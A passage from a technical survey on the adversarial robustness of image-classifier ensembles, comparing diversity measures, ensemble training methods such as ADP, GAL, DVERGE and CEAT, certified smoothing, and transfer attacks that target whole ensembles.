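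increase in the receiver's loss ≈ ε × ‖receiver's gradient‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack therefore transfers well if the receiver's loss is steep and the gradients point in similar directions. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. On an irregular loss surface, the attacker may end up at a local peak that exists only in that model. Simpler models usually have smoother surfaces and so make better sources.

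They confirmed all three factors on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression and random forests to deep networks. They also note that examples which fool the source model with high confidence transfer better than those that barely cross its decision boundary. Several of the attacks in the Georgia Tech tests searched for the smallest change that would fool the target, so the examples they produced were probably less likely to transfer.

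None of the three factors can be calculated from a list of right and wrong answers, which is all that correctness kappa uses. Measuring the angle between gradients is not enough either, because models that look well separated under one norm can fail together under another. If each private signal in the constructed example is a single input feature with a weight of 1, the cosine between two models' gradients is only 0.09, which means they are nearly at right angles. Under an L2 budget, an attacker following one model's gradient would put most of the change into that model's private signal. An L-infinity attack moves every feature by the same amount, so the 1,000 shared features together have ten times the effect of the private one (own calculation).

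Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, build on this work and report that taking smaller steps in training (a lower learning rate) improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%. They attribute the improvement to a less smooth receiver, whose gradients line up less well with those of a typical source. This is hard to reconcile fully with the advice from Demontis and colleagues to make the receiver's gradients smaller, although smoothness describes how quickly a gradient changes, not how large it is. The less smooth models were also easier to attack with repeated queries.

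### When fooled models give different wrong answers

Defenders of the kappa procedure can reply that two fooled models often assign different wrong labels. An attacker's chosen label can therefore transfer much less often than errors in general, as happened in one of Wei and Liu's tests. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the type of model matters, since the radial basis function network matched the deep network's wrong labels much less often than the linear classifier did.

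How much this helps depends on how many members the attack fools. Suppose an attack has fooled the member it targets in an ensemble of five, and fools each of the other four independently with the same probability. The correct label needs three votes to win if all the fooled members give the same wrong label, but only two if they all give different ones. The table shows how often the correct label wins a plurality vote (own calculation).

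| Chance that the attack fools each other member | Fooled members all agree | Fooled members all differ |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 59% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 5% |

The other networks in the Georgia Tech tests on CIFAR-10 had error rates close to one third, so different wrong labels could help a lot there. They can't make the vote correct when an attack fools almost every member, but the system could still use the disagreement to flag the input. In a task with only two classes, such as deciding whether network traffic is malicious, each input has only one possible wrong label, so this advantage disappears.

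Attackers can also try to make a chosen label transfer between models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports highly effective targeted examples that transfer, and the input attacks that transferred in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* were also targeted. The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that using models that disagree may make it harder to force one particular wrong answer and may make some attacks easier to detect. It does not show that the ensemble will still give the correct answer, or that models with low kappa on natural inputs will choose different wrong labels when attacked.

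### Measuring diversity under attack

A better measure would have to include the attack in its definition. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, propose one for ensembles that average their members' outputs. For m members fⱼ with average f̄, an input x with correct output y, and perturbations δ within the budget, the diversity is:

(1/m) Σⱼ max over δ of (fⱼ(x + δ) − y)² − max over δ of (f̄(x + δ) − y)²

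Diversity here is the members' average loss when the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each one, minus the ensemble's loss when a single perturbation has to work against the average. It is high if the perturbations that hurt the members most are not the ones that hurt the ensemble. Bian and Chen's diversity term is also a difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's. This measure assumes an attacker who aims at the whole ensemble, so it does not directly measure transfer from one target model.

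Guo and colleagues prove that computing this measure of diversity exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. They turn the list into a network in which raising an input feature represents "true" and lowering it represents "false", while a maximum represents "or" and a minimum represents "and". They then make two versions of the network that require an extra input feature to move in opposite directions, so no perturbation can raise the average of the two above zero. The pair's diversity reaches a certain value exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together.

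This means no known method can compute the diversity efficiently for every pair of networks, though good approximations or easy cases may exist. The search for the worst perturbation makes the problem hard, and kappa takes little computation because it leaves that search out.

The approximation that Guo and colleagues use treats each model as linear near the input. The largest squared loss an attacker can cause is then (|f − y| + ε‖∇f‖)², where ε is the budget and ‖∇f‖ the size of the gradient in the norm that matches the budget. Expanding the square splits the diversity into three terms, with all outputs and gradients taken at the natural input:

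- Prediction diversity: (1/m) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²
- Gradient diversity: (ε²/m) Σⱼ (‖∇fⱼ‖² − ‖∇f̄‖²)
- Cross diversity: (2ε/m) Σⱼ (‖∇fⱼ‖ · |fⱼ − y| − ‖∇f̄‖ · |f̄ − y|)

The ensemble's loss under attack is the members' average loss minus these three terms. Prediction diversity is the term closest to what kappa measures, because it depends only on the outputs for natural inputs. It is also the only term that does not grow with ε, so it matters least when the attack is strongest.

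Guo and colleagues give an example with two pairs of linear models. The first pair is f₁ = x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = x₁ − 3x₂, with input (1, 0), correct output 1 and an L2 budget of 2. They choose the second pair to have the same average loss and the same cosine between its gradients as the first. The values of the separate terms below were calculated for this report from their formulas.

| | First pair | Second pair |
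|---|---|---|
| Members' average loss under attack | 24 | 24 |
| Cosine between the gradients | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble's loss under attack | 8.0 | 7.2 |

Guo and colleagues use the example to show that the angle between gradients does not determine how robust an ensemble is. The example also shows that models can agree on natural inputs and still differ in ways that protect an ensemble. The two models in each pair give identical outputs on the natural input, but averaging them cuts the loss under attack by about two thirds because their gradients partly cancel. This is the reverse of the constructed example with shared features, where models that disagree share a weakness.

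In tests with small networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, gradient and cross diversity were generally larger than prediction diversity. Guo and colleagues then developed a training method that penalises ensemble members for giving similar wrong answers on adversarial examples. They compared it with seven other methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10, and it had the highest robust accuracy on all three under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 47.9%, compared with 42.2% for the next-best method, which also used adversarial training but encouraged different predictions on natural inputs. That second method scored 0% without adversarial training.

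The diversity term contributed little, and most of the robustness came from making each member harder to fool. When Guo and colleagues removed the term and kept the adversarial training, robust accuracy under another strong attack fell by only about 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, for example from 52.0% to 50.8% on CIFAR-10.

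## Training models to have different weaknesses

Choosing from a pool of trained models works only if some of them already have different weaknesses. Several research groups have instead trained the members of an ensemble together, with a loss term that penalises shared weaknesses. These methods can greatly reduce how often an attack on one member also fools another. But when attackers target the whole ensemble, most of the remaining robustness has usually come from adversarial training, and diversity has often added only a few percentage points.

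### Spreading probability over different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. ADP lets all the members agree on the correct label but trains them to give higher probabilities to different wrong ones. If an attack then lowers the probability of the correct class in every member, the members should tend to choose different wrong labels. Pang and colleagues rejected the kind of diversity that correctness kappa measures because modern networks label nearly all their training pictures correctly, so members could only err on different pictures if training made them err more often.

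For each training picture, ADP removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and rescales the rest into a vector of length 1. The diversity of the ensemble is the squared volume that these vectors span, which equals the determinant of the table of cosines between them. For three members whose vectors all have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, it is 0.028. If the vectors are at right angles, it is 1, the maximum. The full loss is:

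Σₖ CEₖ − α · H(f̄) − β · log(diversity)

CEₖ is the ordinary loss of member k. H(f̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it is higher when that prediction spreads probability more evenly over the classes.

Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term, because the best solution is then for every member to put all its probability on the correct class, leaving none to spread over the wrong ones. Their main experiments used α = 2 with three members and ten classes. For those values, their formula implies that the ideal member gives the correct class a probability of 0.59 and splits the other 0.41 among three wrong classes to which the other members give zero probability (own calculation). ADP therefore trains its members to be much less confident than usual.

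Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. Under projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, robust accuracy was 23.4% with ordinary training and 48.4% with ADP. Training with only ADP's entropy term raised it to 43.2%, about four fifths of the full gain. The entropy term also made the members more diverse, so these results don't separate the effect of diversity from that of lower confidence. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ADP raised robust accuracy less at the same budget, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

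ADP had little effect on accuracy on natural inputs. The members' average error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's error fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

These attacks were too weak to establish how robust the ensembles were. Projected gradient descent took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. It also started from a random point within the budget, so a pixel value that started on the wrong side of its original value could not reach the limit on the other side, even if all ten steps went the right way. If the start is uniformly random, this applies to about half of the pixel values. The same attack without a random start can reach the limit, but a single step in the wrong direction leaves a pixel value at 80% of it (own calculations). At a budget of 0.01, the version with the random start was weaker, leaving the ADP ensemble with 48.4% accuracy, compared with 46.6% for the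 version without.

Later researchers were much more critical of ensembles trained for this kind of diversity. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites tests in which they remained "highly non-robust". *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also describes them as less robust than expected, citing *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 re-evaluation of published defences by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and others.

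Li and colleagues also retested ADP with adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 46.0% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent but only 36.1% under AutoAttack. This was the largest drop for any method in their comparison, so a weak attack is especially likely to overstate ADP's robustness.

ADP also had no clear advantage over adversarial training in the original tests. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.02, the ADP ensemble had 30.4% accuracy and an adversarially trained ensemble had 32.8%, while combining the two methods gave 36.2%. ADP did slightly better than adversarial training under the other attacks.

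### Turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, aimed at transfer more directly. They trained the members to have input gradients that point in different directions, so that a step which harms one should do less harm to the rest. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) adds up the exponentials of the cosines between all pairs of gradients and takes the logarithm:

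GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ × GAL, where λ controls the balance between accuracy and diversity.

Kariyappa and Qureshi chose this formula as a smooth approximation to the largest cosine in the ensemble, so that training would concentrate on the most similar pair. But the result is closer to an average. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a pair with identical gradients gets only 2.7 times the weight of a pair at right angles. The number of models also limits how far apart their gradients can be. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the average pairwise cosine among five can't fall below −0.25 (own calculations).

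Many networks use ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input and so produces many zeros in the gradient. These zeros block the training signal from GAL, so Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with a version that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

The tests covered only transferred attacks. The attacker knew the training data and network design but not the weights, and crafted adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of five-member ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10. The momentum attack takes repeated steps along a running average of the gradients.

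| Training of the ensemble | Natural inputs | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.03 | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.09 | Momentum attack, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 28.8% | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 58.4% | 32.4% | 50.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.9% | 50.7% | 74.1% |

GAL greatly reduced transfer but lowered natural accuracy by about five percentage points. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples crafted on other, fixed models, did better on every attack in the table and lowered natural accuracy by only one point. Combining the two methods improved robustness further, but most of GAL's loss in natural accuracy returned.

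The angle between models' gradients also doesn't fully predict whether attacks transfer. In the constructed example with shared features, the gradients were almost at right angles, but an L-infinity attack still fooled every model. When Li and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained version of GAL directly with AutoAttack, its accuracy was 34.7%, slightly lower than ADP's.

### Training each member against the others

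Yang and colleagues thought that ADP and GAL failed because neither measured the shared weakness itself. Their method, DVERGE, is based on the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks rely on the same fragile features. It extracts the fragile features that one member uses and trains the other members not to respond to them.

Suppose the training data contain a picture of a dog, x, and a picture of a cat, xₛ. DVERGE alters the cat within the perturbation budget until one layer of member i responds to it much as it responds to the dog:

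x′ = the picture z within ε of xₛ that minimises ‖hᵢ(z) − hᵢ(x)‖²

Here hᵢ is the output of the chosen layer. The result, x′, still looks like a cat to a person, but member i tends to label it "dog". If member j also labels it "dog", the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues define the diversity of a pair as the average of each member's loss on the other's altered pictures, with "dog" treated as the correct label. A high loss means that neither member is misled by the other's fragile features.

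Maximising this quantity directly would be unstable, because a loss has no upper limit. DVERGE therefore trains member j to give the altered picture its original label, "cat":

minimise the average, over pictures and layers, of Σᵢ≠ⱼ lossⱼ(x′ᵢ, yₛ)

where x′ᵢ is the picture altered for member i and yₛ is the label of the original picture. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) writes out the longer form of this loss, which also includes the ordinary loss on natural inputs. Yang and colleagues dropped that part because the altered pictures are so close to natural ones that learning to label them correctly also teaches the member to label natural pictures.

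Training starts with ordinary networks, which already have useful features to separate. The members then take turns doing a training step, each using pictures altered for all the others. The method picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data so that the members don't adapt to just one. Training takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

In adversarial training, a model learns to resist attacks on itself and must give up many fragile features, which lowers its natural accuracy. A model in a DVERGE ensemble can keep a fragile feature as long as the other members do not rely on it. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members of ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10, with little loss of natural accuracy. They also report that adding members made the ensembles more robust to transferred attacks.

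Each member of an ensemble trained this way may still be easy to fool. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search for a change that exploits several separate weaknesses at once. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE mainly against transferred attacks and suggest adding adversarial training for white-box robustness. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test such a combination and measured 44.3% robust accuracy, eight percentage points more than ADP and almost ten more than GAL.

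### When smoother members share more weaknesses

Gradients that point in different directions offer little protection if they change direction quickly. Suppose a model's gradient can change by at most β times the distance that the input moves. If an attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along another model's gradient, a standard inequality limits the change in the first model's loss:

ε‖g‖ cos φ − βε²/2 ≤ change in loss ≤ ε‖g‖ cos φ + βε²/2

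Here g is the first model's gradient and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With ε = 0.5 and a g of length 1 at right angles to the second model's gradient, a β of 0.4 limits any increase in loss to 0.05. A β of 8 allows an increase of up to 1, twice what a linear approximation predicts for two identical gradients (own calculation).

*TRS* (2021), short for transferability reduced smooth, combines both conditions in one training method. Its loss is the members' average classification loss plus a penalty averaged over all pairs of members. The penalty increases as the two members' gradients become more similar and as the members become less smooth, and two adjustable weights set the balance between these parts. *LOTOS* (2024) describes the smoothing step as a heuristic but reports that TRS outperformed the earlier methods. Tests by Li and colleagues only partly support that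 ranking, since TRS with adversarial training added had 39.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, better than ADP and GAL but worse than DVERGE.

Another form of smoothness can make an ensemble worse. The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits how far its output can move when its input changes:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

A low L makes a single network harder to fool, because small changes to the input can have only small effects on the output. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that lowering L also makes adversarial examples transfer more often between networks, so an ensemble gains less from it than a single network does. This is consistent with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks crafted on smoother models transfer better.

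A simple calculation shows how more robust members can produce a less robust vote. Suppose an attack fools the member it targets 90% of the time in an ensemble of three, and each success transfers to each of the other two 20% of the time, independently. The attack then fools the target and at least one other member 0.9 × (1 − 0.8²) = 32% of the time. If smoothing lowers the first rate to 60% but raises transfer to 50%, the attack defeats the majority 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 45% of the time. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

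LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles) is meant to keep the benefit of a low L without the extra transfer. Most layers in a network multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant. This stretches the input more in some directions than in others, and the most a layer can stretch it is that layer's Lipschitz constant. In a simple chain of layers, L is at most the product of these constants if the units between the layers do not amplify changes. With 20 layers that each stretch by up to 1.5, L is at most about 3,300. If training caps each layer's constant at 1, L is at most 1 (own calculations).

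Two members with capped layers can still stretch the same directions most. LOTOS trains matching layers in each pair of members so that the directions one layer stretches most are at right angles to those the other stretches most. Suppose each of two layers stretches its main direction, the one it stretches most, by a factor of 1 and everything at right angles to it by a factor of at most 0.2. A change of length 0.5 along the first layer's main direction moves that layer's output by 0.5. It would move the second layer's output by the same amount if the layers shared a main direction, but by at most 0.1 if their main directions were at right angles (own calculation). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny describes the method as highly efficient for convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks.

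LOTOS therefore separates the members layer by layer, while GAL and TRS act on the gradient of the whole network. Single layers are easier to control exactly, but this controls less directly which changes to a picture will fool two complete networks.

### Concentrating on disputed inputs

If two members of a three-member ensemble disagree about a picture, the third decides the result. Li and colleagues' method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), therefore gives such pictures more weight when it trains the third member.

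Call the members a, b and c. For an adversarial example x̃ made from a picture x, let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that b and c give the correct class. The extra loss for member a is:

μ · exp(μ|h_b − h_c|) · |fₐ(x̃) − fₐ(x)|²

The last factor penalises a for changing its output under attack. If b and c agree exactly, the exponential is 1. If one gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the exponential is about 55 with μ = 5 (own calculation). A similar term, with its own constant λ, gives more weight to natural inputs on which b and c disagree. The attack used in training targets the average of all three members. Each member has its own optimiser, the procedure that updates its weights.

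CEAT had the highest robust accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison, although it is not designed to make the ensemble members different. The comparison used white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031 on ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. Under AutoAttack, the more robust version of CEAT reached 51.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.7% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.7%, compared with 22.3%.

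Most of this lead comes from plain adversarial training against the whole ensemble, not from the new weighting. When Li and colleagues removed all the extra loss terms and kept only that training, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 56.4%, compared with 59.3% for the full method and 51.4% for the best rival. Removing only the exponential factor lowered accuracy by less than one point. Guo and colleagues found much the same when they removed the diversity term from their method.

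Mixing architectures also added little. An ensemble of ResNet-20, ResNet-26 and ResNet-32 reached 52.8% under AutoAttack, one point more than three ResNet-20 networks, even though two of its members were larger. The comparison with rival methods in this test is less reliable because GAL and TRS have exactly the same five figures for three different networks as for four identical ones, which is probably a copying error.

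Li and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for CEAT, and they offer no certificate of robustness. They also did not compare the ensemble with one larger adversarially trained network that uses the same computing time, so it is unclear whether three small networks are a good use of that time.

### Changing the gradients with random filters

An ensemble can be built around a single network. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) keeps one trained classifier unchanged and puts four small filters in front of it. Each picture passes through one filter, chosen at random, which adds a small learned correction. Each filter has only 864 weights, not counting constants (own calculation), so the defence takes little extra time or memory.

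Attackers usually defeat random defences by averaging the gradient over many random choices and following the directions that remain. Guesmi and Shafique try to leave the attacker no consistent direction to follow. They define the gradient consensus of two filters as the squared cosine between the gradients computed through each of them:

Γ = cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Unlike GAL, this measure treats opposite gradients as fully aligned, so minimising it pushes gradients towards right angles. Comparing gradients exactly would take a lot of computation, so the training method uses random probes. It penalises similar responses in the filters alone and in the filters combined with the classifier. Two further terms preserve natural accuracy and train the filters on adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier.

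Guesmi and Shafique also state a bound in which the chance of transfer is proportional to Γ, but their proof outline does not support a bound this tight. They start from the first-order increase in loss, which is proportional to the cosine, and then square the cosine without a clear reason. If the cosine is 0.1, Γ is 0.01, which is ten times smaller.

The experiments give better evidence that the separation terms matter. On ImageNet, with a ResNet classifier and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, filters trained without these terms had 75.7% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the filters, but only 3.7% against an adaptive attacker who averaged over them. Adding the terms raised accuracy against the adaptive attacker to 53.8% and hardly changed it against the other.

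However, the adaptive attack sampled only five random choices at each step. Guesmi and Shafique tried more samples with a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, and accuracy fell steadily:

| L-infinity budget | 5 samples per step | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

The attack could be stronger and use less computation. If the system picks one of four filters with equal probability, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient from just four gradients, one for each filter. Five random samples miss at least one filter 77% of the time (own calculation). Accuracy under the exact attack might therefore be lower than any of these figures.

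Guesmi and Shafique emphasise another adaptive attack more, which also replaces the filters' true gradients with a simple approximation. It left the ResNet system with 60.2% accuracy. But the filters are differentiable, so an attacker can use their true gradients instead, which lowered accuracy to 53.8%.

The same ResNet design with adversarial training had 16.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 3.1% under AutoAttack. Guesmi and Shafique did not match the training compute of the two defences, and some of the baseline results look doubtful. For example, adversarial training on the Inception-v3 classifier had 2.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 7.3% under AutoAttack, which includes versions of the same attack and should be at least as strong. DRIFT has no robustness certificate, so a better attack could still reduce its accuracy.

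### Guarantees from noisy copies

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine an ensemble with randomised smoothing, a method that can guarantee a prediction against every attack within an L2 budget. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and chooses the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, the prediction cannot change within the radius:

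R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 (own calculation). Because p comes from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence and not with absolute certainty. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly with a guarantee at least that large.

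CEAR treats an ensemble as the classifier that labels each noisy copy. It trains five networks with different amounts of noise and labels from a "teacher" network. These labels are lists of probabilities, and each member's temperature setting controls how even they are. The differences between members should make attacks less likely to transfer between them and make the vote on noisy copies more stable. One version gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. Another takes the geometric median of the members' predictions, the point with the smallest total distance to them, which limits the influence of a single extreme member.

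The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two noise levels. Smoothed weighted ensembling (SWEEN) is an earlier method that also uses several smoothed networks.

| Defence | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 1 | Time for 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 37% | 11% | 33 seconds |
| SWEEN | 46% | 16% | 164 seconds |
| CEAR, weighted, same noise for all members | 47% | 15% | Not given |
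| CEAR, weighted, different noise | 49% | 20% | 162 seconds |

Using different noise levels added two points at the smaller radius and five at the larger one, so some of the improvement over a single network seems to come from diversity. But the ensemble takes about five times as long to run, and Sadig and colleagues did not compare it with a single network that takes equally long. They also left out adversarially trained smoothed networks, which would have been a stronger baseline.

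Their separate transfer test exaggerates the ensemble's advantage. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% of the time against the single network. But the attacker targeted the single network directly and only one member of the ensemble at a time. Even when attacked this way, an ensemble was not always safer. In the L2 test, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against SWEEN and 33% of the time against the single network.

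The certificate holds whether or not attacks transfer between members, and it applies even to an attacker who knows every member. However, it covers few pictures at the budgets used in other studies. An L-infinity change of 0.031 to a CIFAR-10 picture can have an L2 length of up to 1.72 (own calculation). CEAR guarantees the correct label at an L2 radius of 1.75 for 10% of pictures, while CEAT labelled 52% correctly under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. CEAR might resist actual attacks on many more pictures than it can certify, and a stronger attack might reduce CEAT's figure.

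### The strongest tests compared

The table lists the strongest published test for seven of these methods. The results for ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE come from the retests by Li and colleagues and combine each method with adversarial training, so they don't show what diversity achieves alone. The DRIFT result uses a different data set and a smaller budget.

| Method | What differs between members | Strongest test | Accuracy |
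|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of the wrong classes | White-box AutoAttack, L-infinity 0.031, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% |
| GAL | Directions of the input gradients | Same | 34.7% |
| TRS | Directions of the gradients, with smoothness added | Same | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Fragile features | Same | 44.3% |
| CEAT | No direct requirement; disputed inputs get more weight | Same | 51.8% |
| DRIFT | Gradients through four filters | Adaptive attack with 20 samples per step, L-infinity 4/255, ImageNet | 38.6% |
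| CEAR | Training noise and label temperature | Certificate against all attacks, L2 radius 1.75, CIFAR-10 | 10% |

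## Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

The kappa defence assumes that the attacker crafts each adversarial example against one model. This assumption is reasonable only for attackers who can't query the system, know nothing about its members and don't expect an ensemble. An attacker who aims at the whole ensemble needs a single permitted change to the input that fools most of its members, and researchers have found such changes for many ensembles that had seemed robust.

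### The condition for a majority vote

An attacker defeats the majority vote on a given picture by finding a single permitted change that makes more than half of the members give a wrong label. If the number of members is odd, the majority is right under every permitted change exactly when no such change exists.

A transfer test takes a change found by attacking one member, which is a single point in S₁, and checks whether that point also lies in S₂ or S₃. The sets may overlap somewhere else, so a change that fools every member can exist even when the transfer rate is zero.

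The condition differs for a plurality vote, where fooled members may split between wrong labels, and for averaging, where one very confident member can determine the result.

If an attack fools most members, voting is less accurate than using a single member, as in the constructed example with shared features. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reports a similar reversal for a defence that adds random noise inside one network and combines the results of 50 noisy runs. On CIFAR-10, combining 50 runs was about 8% more accurate than a single run under weak attacks, but less accurate once the average distortion exceeded 0.93. The paper conjectures that strong attacks fool most of the runs.

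### How much ideal diversity can add

A calculation shows how much protection a vote could give if the members had nothing in common. Suppose member i computes a margin wᵢ·x + bᵢ on a picture x and is right when the margin is positive. Suppose also that every member has the same margin m on the picture, and that the weight vectors wᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

To fool one member, the attacker moves the picture a distance m against that member's weights (strictly, slightly more than m). This leaves the other margins unchanged because the weights are at right angles. Fooling k members takes k such steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem their combined L2 length is:

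√(m² + m² + … + m²) = m√k

To defeat a vote of three, an attacker must fool two members, which takes an L2 perturbation of 1.41m. With nine members, the attacker must fool five, which takes 2.24m. Running nine models instead of one therefore takes nine times the computation but only slightly more than doubles the perturbation the attacker needs. If the margins differ, the attacker can choose the majority that is easiest to fool, so a few very robust members do not help.

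Weights that point in partly opposite directions would make the ensemble harder to fool. If every pair of weight vectors has cosine c, fooling k members takes a perturbation of size m√[k / (1 + (k − 1)c)]. The lowest cosine that every pair among N members can share is −1/(N − 1), and fooling a majority then takes a perturbation of size m√(N + 1). Even a small positive cosine limits the benefit of adding members. With c = 0.1, the required perturbation stays below 3.2m however large the ensemble is.

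Orthogonal weights don't guarantee any protection under an L-infinity budget. If each member uses a different set of pixels, the attacker can change all the sets at once, because the budget limits each pixel separately. A budget large enough to fool one member is then enough to fool all of them. Members that use the same pixels can add protection if the signs of their weights are unrelated. Two such members have the same sign on only half of the pixels, so fooling both takes twice the budget.

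The table gives the cost of defeating the vote as a multiple of the cost of fooling one member (own calculations).

| Members | Members to fool | L2, weights at right angles | L2, weights as opposed as possible | L-infinity, separate pixels | L-infinity, same pixels with unrelated signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1 | 2.67 |

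These figures describe linear members, whereas the gradients of real networks can change direction within a short distance.

### Attackers with ensembles of their own

An attacker without access to the defender's models can craft adversarial examples against several stand-in models instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed this approach in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They hypothesized that a change to an input that fools several models is more likely to fool another one too. The attack averages the stand-ins' probabilities and searches for a change that makes the averaged prediction wrong.

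"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" tested attacks on several networks at once, using five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 pictures that all five labelled correctly. When untargeted examples were crafted against one network, the other four still labelled 5% to 39% of them correctly, averaging 20%. The fifth network labelled at most 6% of the examples crafted against the other four correctly, averaging 3% (averages are own calculations). The examples crafted against four networks also needed smaller changes to the pictures.

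Crafting examples against several networks at once also helped targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. Targeted examples made against one network produced the chosen label in another at most 4% of the time. Examples made against four networks produced it in a fifth between 11% and 46% of the time. This weakens the argument that fooled models will disagree about the wrong label, since an attacker with several substitute models can sometimes make them agree.

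Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. In the linear calculation, this would mean that fooling several networks at once takes a larger change to the picture. But when they plotted the region around one picture, the boundaries where the networks stopped giving the correct label lined up closely, so the same change could fool several networks even though their gradients at the picture differed.

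The changes in these tests were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 on a scale from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, now a common standard, limits each pixel's change to 8, so the near-perfect transfer rates may not hold for smaller budgets.

Later work has improved the way attackers combine their stand-ins. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, tried to reduce the variation between the models' gradients because this variation can lead the search to a poor solution. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, addressed transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which tend to rely on different parts of a picture. Hiding the areas that mattered most to one convolutional network lowered the accuracy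 of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but that of transformers by less than 10%. Their attack therefore combines gradients from both the areas a stand-in relies on and those it neglects.

In the basic version of their ImageNet test, simple averaging succeeded 20% of the time against nine transformers and 28% against eight convolutional networks. The new attack succeeded 47% and 51% of the time, respectively. Mixing architectures still makes transfer harder, but an attacker who expects the mixture can regain much of the lost success rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, still describe black-box attacks as much less successful than white-box ones.

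### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three such combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, and defeated all three with small changes to the input.

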